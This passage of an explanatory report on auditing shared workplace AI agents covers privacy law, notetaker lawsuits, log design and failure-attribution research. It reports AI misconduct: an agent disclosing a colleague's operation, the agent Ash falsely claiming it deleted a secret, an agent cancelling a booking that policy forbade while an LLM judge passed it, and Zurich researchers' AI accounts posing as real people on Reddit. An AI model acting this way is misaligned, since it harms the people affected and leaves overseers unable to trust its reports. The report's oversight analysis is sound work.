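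Deletion can also break a hash chain. A common solution is to keep the text outside the chain. If $c_i$ is the text of message $i$ and $s_i$ is a random string stored beside it, the chained record holds only

$$d_i = H(s_i \,\|\, c_i)$$

along with details such as the time and the sender. When Femi withdraws, the team deletes $c_i$ and $s_i$. The chain still matches, and an auditor can see that a message existed without reading it. Without the random string, someone could guess a short message such as "yes", calculate its hash and check whether it matched. The remaining record still shows that Femi wrote something at a certain time, so the team needs a justification for keeping it that doesn't depend on Femi's consent.

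### European law on consent and notice at work

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Article 4 defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Recital 32 excludes silence and pre-ticked boxes. Article 7 allows people to withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful.

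Consent is a weak basis for recording employees because they depend on the employer who asks for it. Recital 43 of the GDPR warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applies this to work in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. It considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse without fear of consequences, and thinks employers should use another legal ground for most data processing at work.

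The Board allows exceptions when people can refuse without adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. People who work with a shared agent rarely have an equivalent alternative. For example, someone who leaves the channel to avoid being logged also misses the discussion.

An employer is therefore more likely to rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6, which requires it to weigh its reasons against the interests and rights of the people affected. Article 21 then lets a person object because of their situation, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. Information about health, such as Hugo's operation, needs a further justification under Article 9, for instance explicit consent.

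Employers have to give notice whichever ground they use. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data from another source, as when the agent reads about the customer in a complaint file. Under Article 14, the employer normally has at most a month to inform the person. An employer is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but it still has to protect the person's interests, for example by publishing the notice.

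In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act also gives employees' elected works councils a right of co-determination over technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. A log that records who asked an agent for what would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

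In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT at a company where employees used their own accounts in a browser. The employer couldn't see what they typed, so the court didn't consider it able to monitor them that way. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that can export a shared agent's transcripts. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in case C-65/23 that an agreement with a works council can't permit what the GDPR forbids.

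Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work, but it doesn't require their consent. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The list probably covers an agent that rates how well each team member handles complaints, but not one that summarises the complaints.

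This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Annex III systems, including these workplace systems. An employer that waits until then to inform its staff may already be breaching the GDPR.

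### Recording rules in the United States

American law on recording conversations depends partly on the state. The federal rule, known as one-party consent, lets a private person record a conversation if they take part in it or if one party has agreed beforehand, unless they record it to commit a crime or another wrongful act (18 U.S.C. § 2511(2)(d)).

California's Penal Code is stricter. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A conversation isn't confidential if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it, so a clear announcement at the start of a meeting may help show that the meeting wasn't confidential, even if nobody answers. Section 631 forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Both sections belong to the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which lets people sue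 for $5,000 per violation. Other states, including Florida and Washington, also have all-party rules.

People in a meeting can be in different states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party consent rule to calls that a company's Georgia office had recorded with clients in California. If anyone joins from California, asking everyone for consent is safest.

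Using software that recognises voices may require a separate agreement. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give notice and obtain written consent before it collects a voiceprint (Braswell, 2026, *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*). The company also needs a schedule for destroying the data. Spoken agreement at the start of a meeting wouldn't meet the requirement for written consent.

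### Otter.ai and other lawsuits

The most closely watched case about notetakers began on 15 August 2025, when Justin Brewer, a California resident, sued Otter.ai. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025) reported his claim that the company records conversations without sufficient consent from participants. In the combined case that followed, seven plaintiffs from California, Illinois and Washington allege that Otter's notetaker joins meetings as a silent participant and keeps recordings and voiceprints, and that Otter uses the material to train its models. Some of the meetings involved a doctor or financial professionals.

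Otter argued that its notetaker was an invited participant and the host's own recording tool. A federal court in California rejected that defence at this stage of the case on 13 August 2026. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that a company can record for a client as a tape recorder would, but the plaintiffs allege that Otter also used the recordings for its own benefit. The host's invitation therefore didn't settle whether the other participants had agreed to Otter's use of the recordings.

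The court let the federal and California wiretap claims proceed, along with the Illinois voiceprint claims and those for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. It dismissed the computer-access claims, the claim under Washington's privacy law, and the common-law privacy claims of all but one plaintiff. Two plaintiffs had called their conversations "private" or "sensitive" without describing them, which the court found insufficient under section 632. A third had described a call with a medical professional about his health, and the court accepted that it could have been confidential.

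The decision concerns only whether the plaintiffs' allegations are sufficient for the case to continue. It does not establish that Otter broke any law, as National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out. It is still a warning to companies that let a vendor train on their meetings, because the training was central to the court's reasoning.

A promise not to train on the data may not always be enough. In August 2025, another judge in the same district let a customer sue ConverseNow, whose voice assistant had taken her pizza order over the phone. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), the judge asked whether ConverseNow could use the call for its own purposes. Under that test, a vendor that could use the data may count as a third party even if it never does. A company would then want technical limits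 on the vendor's access as well as a contract.

Other rulings have gone the other way. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in May that early decisions had favoured both plaintiffs and defendants, with no clear rule. In October, *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a California federal judge had dismissed claims that Google trained its AI through software it supplied to Home Depot. The judge sent claims by people who had called several other companies to arbitration. Plaintiffs continue to file new cases. *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* (Ruehr, 2026) mentions a complaint alleging that a Granola notetaker joined video calls without participants' knowledge. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes further claims over voice agents and built-in assistants.

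Bystanders have received small payments. On 13 October 2026, a court approved a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded people when nobody had tried to activate it. National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!* reports that the settlement covers users and members of their households. The parties expected people whose conversations were recorded to receive about $2 to $10 each, and buyers of Google's devices about $18 to $56. Claimants had to identify the Google account linked to the device, which a relative could probably do. The settlement doesn't cover visitors who lived elsewhere, even if the device recorded them in the same conversation.

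### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

People in a meeting may at least see a notetaker's name on the screen. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and others try to change their minds, without telling its members. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed a personal history. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

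The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the researchers' accounts earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The moderators informed members on 26 April 2025, in a post called *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, and filed a complaint with the university.

The researchers replied that a university ethics committee had reviewed the study and that a member of their team had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify the study. People who knew they were arguing with an AI would have behaved differently, so asking each person for consent beforehand would have spoiled the experiment.

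The moderators objected that members had come to talk to other people and had not volunteered for an experiment. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the ethics committee. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

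The concern about spoiling the experiment is a reasonable argument against telling each person in advance, but not against asking the moderators or recruiting volunteers who agreed to talk to accounts that might be AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without placing AI replies in live discussions. The ethics review and the checks on each comment may have reduced the harm, but they couldn't replace the consent of a community whose rules forbade what the researchers did.

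In their instructions, the researchers also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. An auditor who found this claim in a transcript would need to see evidence of the users' consent before relying on it.

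## Deciding what to keep, who may read it and for what

Someone who agrees to let an agent keep a log may not expect their manager to read it. The log that lets an auditor check the chair order also shows how often Elif needs help and that Femi had a court hearing. An employer that keeps everything can answer almost any later question about the agent, but it also holds a detailed record of its staff.

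Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data its purpose requires, and forbids keeping the data longer than necessary or reusing it for an incompatible purpose. These limits all depend on the purpose, so the organisation has to write down what the log is for before it decides anything else. The purpose needs to be narrow, such as "to investigate complaints about the agent's actions", because a broad one such as "to improve productivity" would justify almost anything.

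### Controls on the log

| Control | Questions an auditor can still answer | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Storing action metadata apart from message text | What the agent did, at whose request, with what permission, and who could see it | Whether the action matched the request, and what a message disclosed |
| Redaction | All five, if a label gives the type of detail and whom it concerns | The detail itself, and anything removed by mistake |
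| Pseudonyms with a separate key | What the agent did, and often with what effect | Who asked, whether they were entitled to, and who saw the result, until someone uses the key |
| Tiered access | All five, for a reader with enough access | Time, and patterns that no single reader can see |
| A log of who read the log | All five | Nothing, though it creates one more record about people |
| Deletion dates | All five until the date, then only what the remaining records cover | Evidence for late complaints |

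Action metadata includes details of an event such as the time, tool, account and trace identifier, but not the words around it. Anthropic partly separates metadata from text. According to its *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API*, usage and cost data come through a different interface from the Compliance API, so a finance department can check its bill without opening conversations. In the chair example, metadata would confirm that the agent placed order 5531 after Greta's approval, but not that Elif had asked for chairs without armrests. File names, calendar titles and email subject lines should be treated as text, because a title like "Hugo, surgery leave" reveals as much as most messages do.

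Redaction removes sensitive parts of the text and leaves the rest. If the software replaces the mention of Hugo's operation with "health detail about a member", an auditor can still see that the agent posted something in the channel that didn't belong there, which a blank would hide.

A pseudonym replaces a name with a code, and someone outside the audit team keeps the key that links the two. Under the GDPR, the coded records are still personal data for anyone who can get the key. The organisation has to decide how long each code lasts. If Ben is "P7" all year, colleagues will probably recognise him from his habits. If he gets a new code for every task, the auditors can't see that the same person keeps asking for files he shouldn't have.

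### An approval without names

Two days after the chair order, Elif asks the agent to cancel it. The agent replies that the supplier charges €300 for cancelling and asks whether to go ahead. Only Greta, who holds the budget, may approve the fee. She writes "Yes, go ahead", and the agent cancels the order.

| Version of the record | Who asks | Who approves | Was the approval valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
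| Full names | Elif | Greta | Yes |
| Names removed | A person | A person | Nobody can tell |
| Pseudonyms | P4 | P2 | Two people took part, but P2's authority is unknown |
| Pseudonyms and roles | P4, member | P2, budget holder | Yes, and anyone who knows the team knows P2 is Greta |

With the names removed, the record would look the same if Elif had approved her own request, or if the approval had come from Iris, the guest who works for a rival supplier and might want the order cancelled. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. An auditor who has only the record without names can't check any of this.

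One solution is to check authority before replacing the names and store the result, for example "approver held authority over order 5531 on 18 March: yes". Most reviews then need neither Greta's name nor her role. But the auditor then has to trust the software that made the check, so they should use the key for a small random sample to see whether the stored answers are right.

### Who may read it, and for how long

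Tiered access gives each reader only what their job requires. Operations staff might see metadata, a reviewer might see the pseudonymised text of one task, and only a named auditor could ask for the key that links pseudonyms to real identities. Anyone requesting more access should state why they need it and which event, period and people the request covers, so that someone else can later check whether they stayed within those limits.

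Without such a limit, a small complaint can lead to a wide search. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a case at a BT contact centre in Dundee, where the company reviewed three months of Teams messages after a single report of platform misuse and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had "approached matters with a completely closed mind". That criticism concerns how the managers decided, so the case doesn't establish that the search was too broad, but it does show how much an employer can read before anyone outside reviews the decision.

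The people in the log should have access too. Ben can't dispute a finding that he asked for the finance folder if he isn't allowed to see the entry. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their own data, though the employer may have to remove other people's words from it.

Recording who reads the log discourages casual browsing, but only if someone other than the readers checks the record. The record can show that a manager opened an employee's messages and when, but not whether the manager told anyone about them. It also can't show who opens a copy that a reader has downloaded.

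Deletion dates should follow the audit schedule. If a company deletes text after 30 days and audits every three months, about two-thirds of the quarter's text will be gone before the audit. The company could instead keep text for four months, which allows a month for the audit, and keep metadata longer. It could also delete the pseudonym key before the metadata. That removes the easiest way to recover the names, although someone who knows the team may still recognise people from what they did.

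### Legal minimums and preservation orders

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12). The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Microsoft keeps records of other companies' agents for 180 days. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so an employer that relied on those records would narrowly miss the minimum once the postponed duties apply.

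The Act sets no log-keeping period for the many team agents outside the high-risk class, so the employer has to choose a period and justify it under the GDPR. If the employer later uses such an agent to evaluate staff, the agent may become high-risk, and the employer may then take on the provider's duties as well under Article 25 of the Act.

A court can also stop deletion. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit already has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can order it to preserve more. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but under the order it had to keep them, even those that users had deleted for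 privacy reasons. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements.

OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Wang also refused a ChatGPT user's request to intervene in the case. On 9 October 2025 she approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve conversations from after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

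A company that promises to delete data should add "unless the law requires us to keep it". It should be able to suspend deletion for one channel without suspending it for all. When a preservation order ends, the company needs to restart the deletion schedule, which is easy to forget. Collecting less protects people more reliably than deleting later, because nobody can make the company preserve text it never recorded.

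### Summaries in place of the text

Another way to limit reading is to have a language model read the conversations and give reviewers a summary of many at once. The approach comes from *Clio*, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information.

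Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in Clio's final groups. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Summaries can reveal patterns that nobody would find by reading one conversation at a time. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But for safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. An auditor who hears that a company uses "a Clio-like system" should ask which settings it uses.

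The method is poor at finding single events. The agent disclosed Hugo's operation once, in a message about moving dates and furniture, so the disclosure would probably be hidden in a group called "planning an office move". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour, determine what a user intended or follow what happened outside the conversation. It also can't prove that something didn't happen.

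*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) later tested how well the privacy protections hold by planting unique strings, such as email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and removing text that matched certain patterns reduced this to zero, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the patterns included the form of the planted strings. Mehta points out that such patterns miss descriptions like "the developer from Palo Alto", and that 25 conversations may not come from 25 people.

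A stronger approach gives a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change what a system publishes. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let $M$ be the method that produces the summaries. For any possible set of results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

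A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, including one conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Urania provides this guarantee by adding random noise when it forms the groups, counts their members and counts keywords. A model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and the model that writes the summaries receives only the most common keywords. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the three steps.

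The guarantee covers one conversation, but a member of a team channel may take part in dozens. If Femi appears in ten, the factor of 2.7 becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is too high a limit to be useful. A system for teams would have to treat everything one person contributed as a single record. That would require more noise, and with only seven people the noise could easily hide most of what the summary was meant to show.

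Researchers disagree about how much protection Clio gives without such a guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines, using invented medical conversations mixed with public ones. Their attacker knew a few facts about the target, could add conversations to the data and could read the summaries. With Claude models, about 1,000 conversations and one known symptom, the best attack named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, a more cautious version gave an answer for only 2% of targets, but all its answers were right.

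Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, reached a more favourable conclusion about the data it released in August 2026. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the sampling period or the question, and the conversations would have to be picked in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could know the period and the question.

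Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a sample of 250,000 conversations from its whole consumer service, but weak for a workplace report, because a colleague may know the target's circumstances, guess which month the report will cover and talk to the agent every day.

Summaries can also be wrong in ways that harm people. If a question requires the model to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, so Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic also warns that the descriptions tend to put conversations in the worst light, so that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the published accuracy figures cover topics but not judgements about behaviour. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that such mistakes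 are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. An auditor can use a summary to decide where to look, but needs the text, or at least the metadata, for a finding about any person or action.

### Smart Reports

Employers can now buy a version of this analysis that examines individual conversations. Anthropic (2026) released Smart Reports as a beta on 10 September. The general release followed on 28 October, according to Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?*, and critical press coverage began in early November.

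Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* explains what managers see in these reports. An administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and one or more products, and can add questions. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them by type of work and attaches a cost to each group. Managers can open a group to see its sessions ranked by cost, each with a date, the type of output and a one-paragraph summary. Administrators can let team leads run reports on their own groups. The available products are chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so the page doesn't suggest that the reports cover Claude Tag's work in Slack channels.

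By default, each session is labelled "User". If the company turns on attribution, a viewer can reveal names, and the system logs each time they do. Some topics, including health, union activity, harassment complaints, political views and feelings about a named person, never get a session summary, and managers can't ask their own questions about them. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las empresas que usan Claude ya pueden leer los* (2026) highlights a section called "Inefficiencies", which reports personal sessions and their cost alongside sessions that produced nothing usable, but only as totals.

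These limits are real, and Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* treats them as an argument against the charge of surveillance. They protect people less well in a small team. If only one person in a group of four handles supplier contracts, a paragraph about a supplier contract identifies that person without naming them, so no entry appears in the log of revealed names. Anthropic's page mentions no minimum team size. Managers can also download a report with the session details intact. The protection for sensitive topics depends on Claude recognising them, and the page gives no error rate for this.

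Anthropic says that companies should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. But this is only an instruction, and a manager who has read that "User" spent €90 on a failed analysis can't easily forget it before an appraisal. In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that the anonymity will last and points out that outsiders used ordinary language models to identify people in an earlier set of Anthropic data.

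### Asking Slackbot what upsets people

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which owns Slack, has described a more direct use. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* quotes him saying on a podcast that he could ask Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, anything about his company, including "What are my employees upset about?" The quoted remarks don't make clear whether the answers drew on private messages or only on channels he could already read.

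The people who complained in a channel were writing to colleagues, so Benioff's question changes both who receives their complaints and what they are used for. The question may still be well meant, and a chief executive can't fix problems without hearing about them. In a large company the answer may identify nobody, but if a manager asks the same question about a team of six, it may well point to one person.

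Employers have other reasons to look at these records. Agents can run up large bills, and Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* presents figures for each group and user as a way to manage them. Companies also need to investigate security incidents, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Folds Claude Code Into Business Plans With Governance Tools* (2025) attributes the Compliance API partly to demand for such oversight. A report may also show that half a team is stuck because nobody has connected a database. Most of these aims require metadata or totals, and a security investigation requires the text of particular sessions, but none requires a manager to browse what subordinates typed.

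Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, warned of "a chilling effect on what people are saying in the workplace". Her comments, which Entrepreneur repeats, concern AI surveillance of employees in general. The same article reports that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large companies have used a firm called Aware to analyse employees' messages. Illingworth wrote in September 2026 that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. Such cases might not become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that employers aren't reading what people type.

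### What people do when they know someone may read

Research on government surveillance gives the critics some support. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Many readers seem to have avoided the articles even though they had no reason to fear punishment for reading them. The study can't rule out every other cause, and it examined surveillance by a government rather than an employer.

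In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring workers improved their performance, which might have justified it. They did find that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, which is a practical reason to tell people exactly who can read a log.

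In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) reports an experiment closer to the auditor's problem. Workers in a Chinese phone factory had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them whenever managers were watching, so the managers got a false picture of how people worked even though they could see the whole floor. When Bernstein put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15%.

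None of these studies examined a shared agent, so the size of any effect in a team channel is unknown. But people who fear a log can easily avoid it by asking the agent in a direct message, using a personal account or settling the matter by phone. If Greta, a budget holder, thinks her response times will appear in her appraisal, she may approve orders before reading them, and the log will make her look prompt and careful.

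## How much context a reviewer needs to judge one action

The log of the chair order shows that Greta approved it at 10:09 and that the agent placed it a minute later. A reviewer who sees only the purchase can't tell whether the agent did anything wrong. Reading the whole channel, the agent's memory and Greta's mailbox would probably give the reviewer enough context, but it would also reveal a lot about people who had nothing to do with the chairs.

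A reviewer can decide how far to read by starting with the action and adding context one step at a time. The table shows these steps for the update of 3 March, in which the agent told six colleagues about Hugo's operation.

| Rung | What the reviewer looks at | What it adds about the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | The message or tool call alone | The agent posted a date, a price and news of an operation |
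| 2. Request | The instruction that led to the action | Carla had asked for an update on the move |
| 3. Thread | The conversation around it | Whether the team was discussing who could help in April |
| 4. Agent's inputs | Its instructions, its memory and the files it had read | Whether it had seen that Hugo wanted the operation kept private |
| 5. Permissions and audience | Who could do and read what at that time | Four people read about the operation who weren't allowed to know |
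| 6. Outside systems | What changed elsewhere | Whether the news also reached a calendar or an email |
| 7. Customs | What the group normally does and expects | Whether members usually give reasons for an absence |

A reviewer who read only the thread might have seen a helpful answer to a reasonable question. The reviewer can be certain that the agent failed only after checking who was allowed to know what it shared.

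A reviewer can move to the next level of context without reading everything at the current one. For example, they can check whether an email left the mail server without opening the agent's memory.

### The lowest rung for each finding

| Finding | Lowest rung that can support it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Request, if it names the recipient; otherwise permissions and audience | The message doesn't show who was supposed to receive it |
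| Exceeded authority | Request, if it sets a limit; otherwise permissions and audience | An authorised order and an unauthorised one can look the same |
| False report | Outside systems | The agent's claim and its transcript may contain the same error |
| Poor judgement | Agent's inputs | A bad result doesn't show that the agent could have known better |

Hindsight is the main danger when a reviewer decides whether an agent showed poor judgement. Suppose the agent books a removal company for a day when the lift is out of service. That was a poor choice if the agent had read a notice about the lift, but bad luck if nobody had sent it one. To tell which, the reviewer needs to see the agent's inputs from before the booking.

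When an agent's report is false, the transcript can mislead a reviewer because it repeats the claim in a record that seems trustworthy. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, and a reviewer could discover that it hadn't only by checking the mailbox.

A group's customs can change a verdict, although they aren't the lowest rung for any of these findings. If a team has agreed to treat a thumbs-up as approval, the emoji can settle whether an action was authorized, which it wouldn't do elsewhere. A reviewer can ask two members separately about the group's customs before either has seen the case. But a custom doesn't replace an individual's agreement. Even if everyone else in the channel talks freely about their health, Hugo had told only Greta about his. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much knowing a group's customs improves a reviewer's verdict.

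### Finding the step that went wrong

Most experiments on partial context come from software debugging. Several AI agents work on a task together and fail, and a language model then has to name the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test called Who&When from 184 such failures. They needed an exact definition of the step responsible. Let $\tau$ be the whole run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace what agent $i$ did at step $t$ with a correct action, let the rest of the run follow correctly from there, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake was decisive if

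$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Three experts also found the task hard. They spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them at first.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models are old and partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures using such logs. They collected 220 new failures with the agents' inputs and configuration included, then tested the effect of removing parts of the record. With the full record, their default method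 found the right step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs it found 19%, and with outputs alone 17%. Accuracy in naming the agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. This is good evidence that the inputs matter, since the runs were the same and only the record changed. But a complete record does not ensure a correct judgment, since the method still picked the wrong step in 70% of cases.

The two studies also assign blame differently. Suppose the agent drafts the chair order with the old office as the delivery address, and Greta approves it without noticing the error. Under the rule in Who&When, the decisive mistake is the agent's draft, because correcting it would have made the delivery succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues would choose Greta's approval, because her job was to check the order and the mistake could still be fixed until she missed it. Both studies label software components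 rather than people, but an auditor faces the same choice and should state which rule they applied.

A reviewer who sees only part of a run's log may be able to tell that the run failed but not where the error began. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 runs in which an agent had to update a record such as a ticket or an order. In 216 of them, they planted a reference to the wrong record at an early step, and later steps correctly carried out the update on that record. Five recent language models read several versions of each run's log. With the full log, they found the step where the error began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. With only metadata or generic OpenTelemetry fields, they detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

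Removing the content of the agent's decisions reduced this figure to zero for every model. The researchers had made the faulty runs in pairs that looked identical without that content, so no reader could have found the origin in more than half of them. Real failures may leave more clues. Still, the experiment shows that if a company keeps only action metadata to protect its staff, a reviewer may see that the wrong order was changed but be unable to tell where the mistake came from.

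Newer tests are larger or label more errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, however. Another test, TRAIL, contains 841 errors that people marked in 148 runs, according to *CatchBench* (2026). That is nearly six per run, which makes it doubtful that a single step is usually the only cause of a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that other researchers have raised this objection, and adds that scores also depend on where in a run the labelled step tends to be. A program that always guessed an early step could do fairly well on some tests without reading the runs.

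### Transcripts compared with final states

The debugging studies start from a known failure, but a reviewer of a shared agent often has to decide whether a failure occurred. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much that decision depends on which records the reviewer uses. The study used 2,160 conversations in which an agent served simulated airline or shop customers and could change a database. A written policy set out which changes were allowed. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and a language model that read the transcript passed it.

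Im compared this kind of judge with two checks that don't use the conversation. One compares the final state of the database, and any required actions, with the correct result. The other, a write check, tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. When the judge read a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the final-state check.

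Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of these verdicts. They found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, including 11 in which it made a change when the task called for none. They considered 55 conversations entirely correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
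|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state check | 40 | 0 | 9 |

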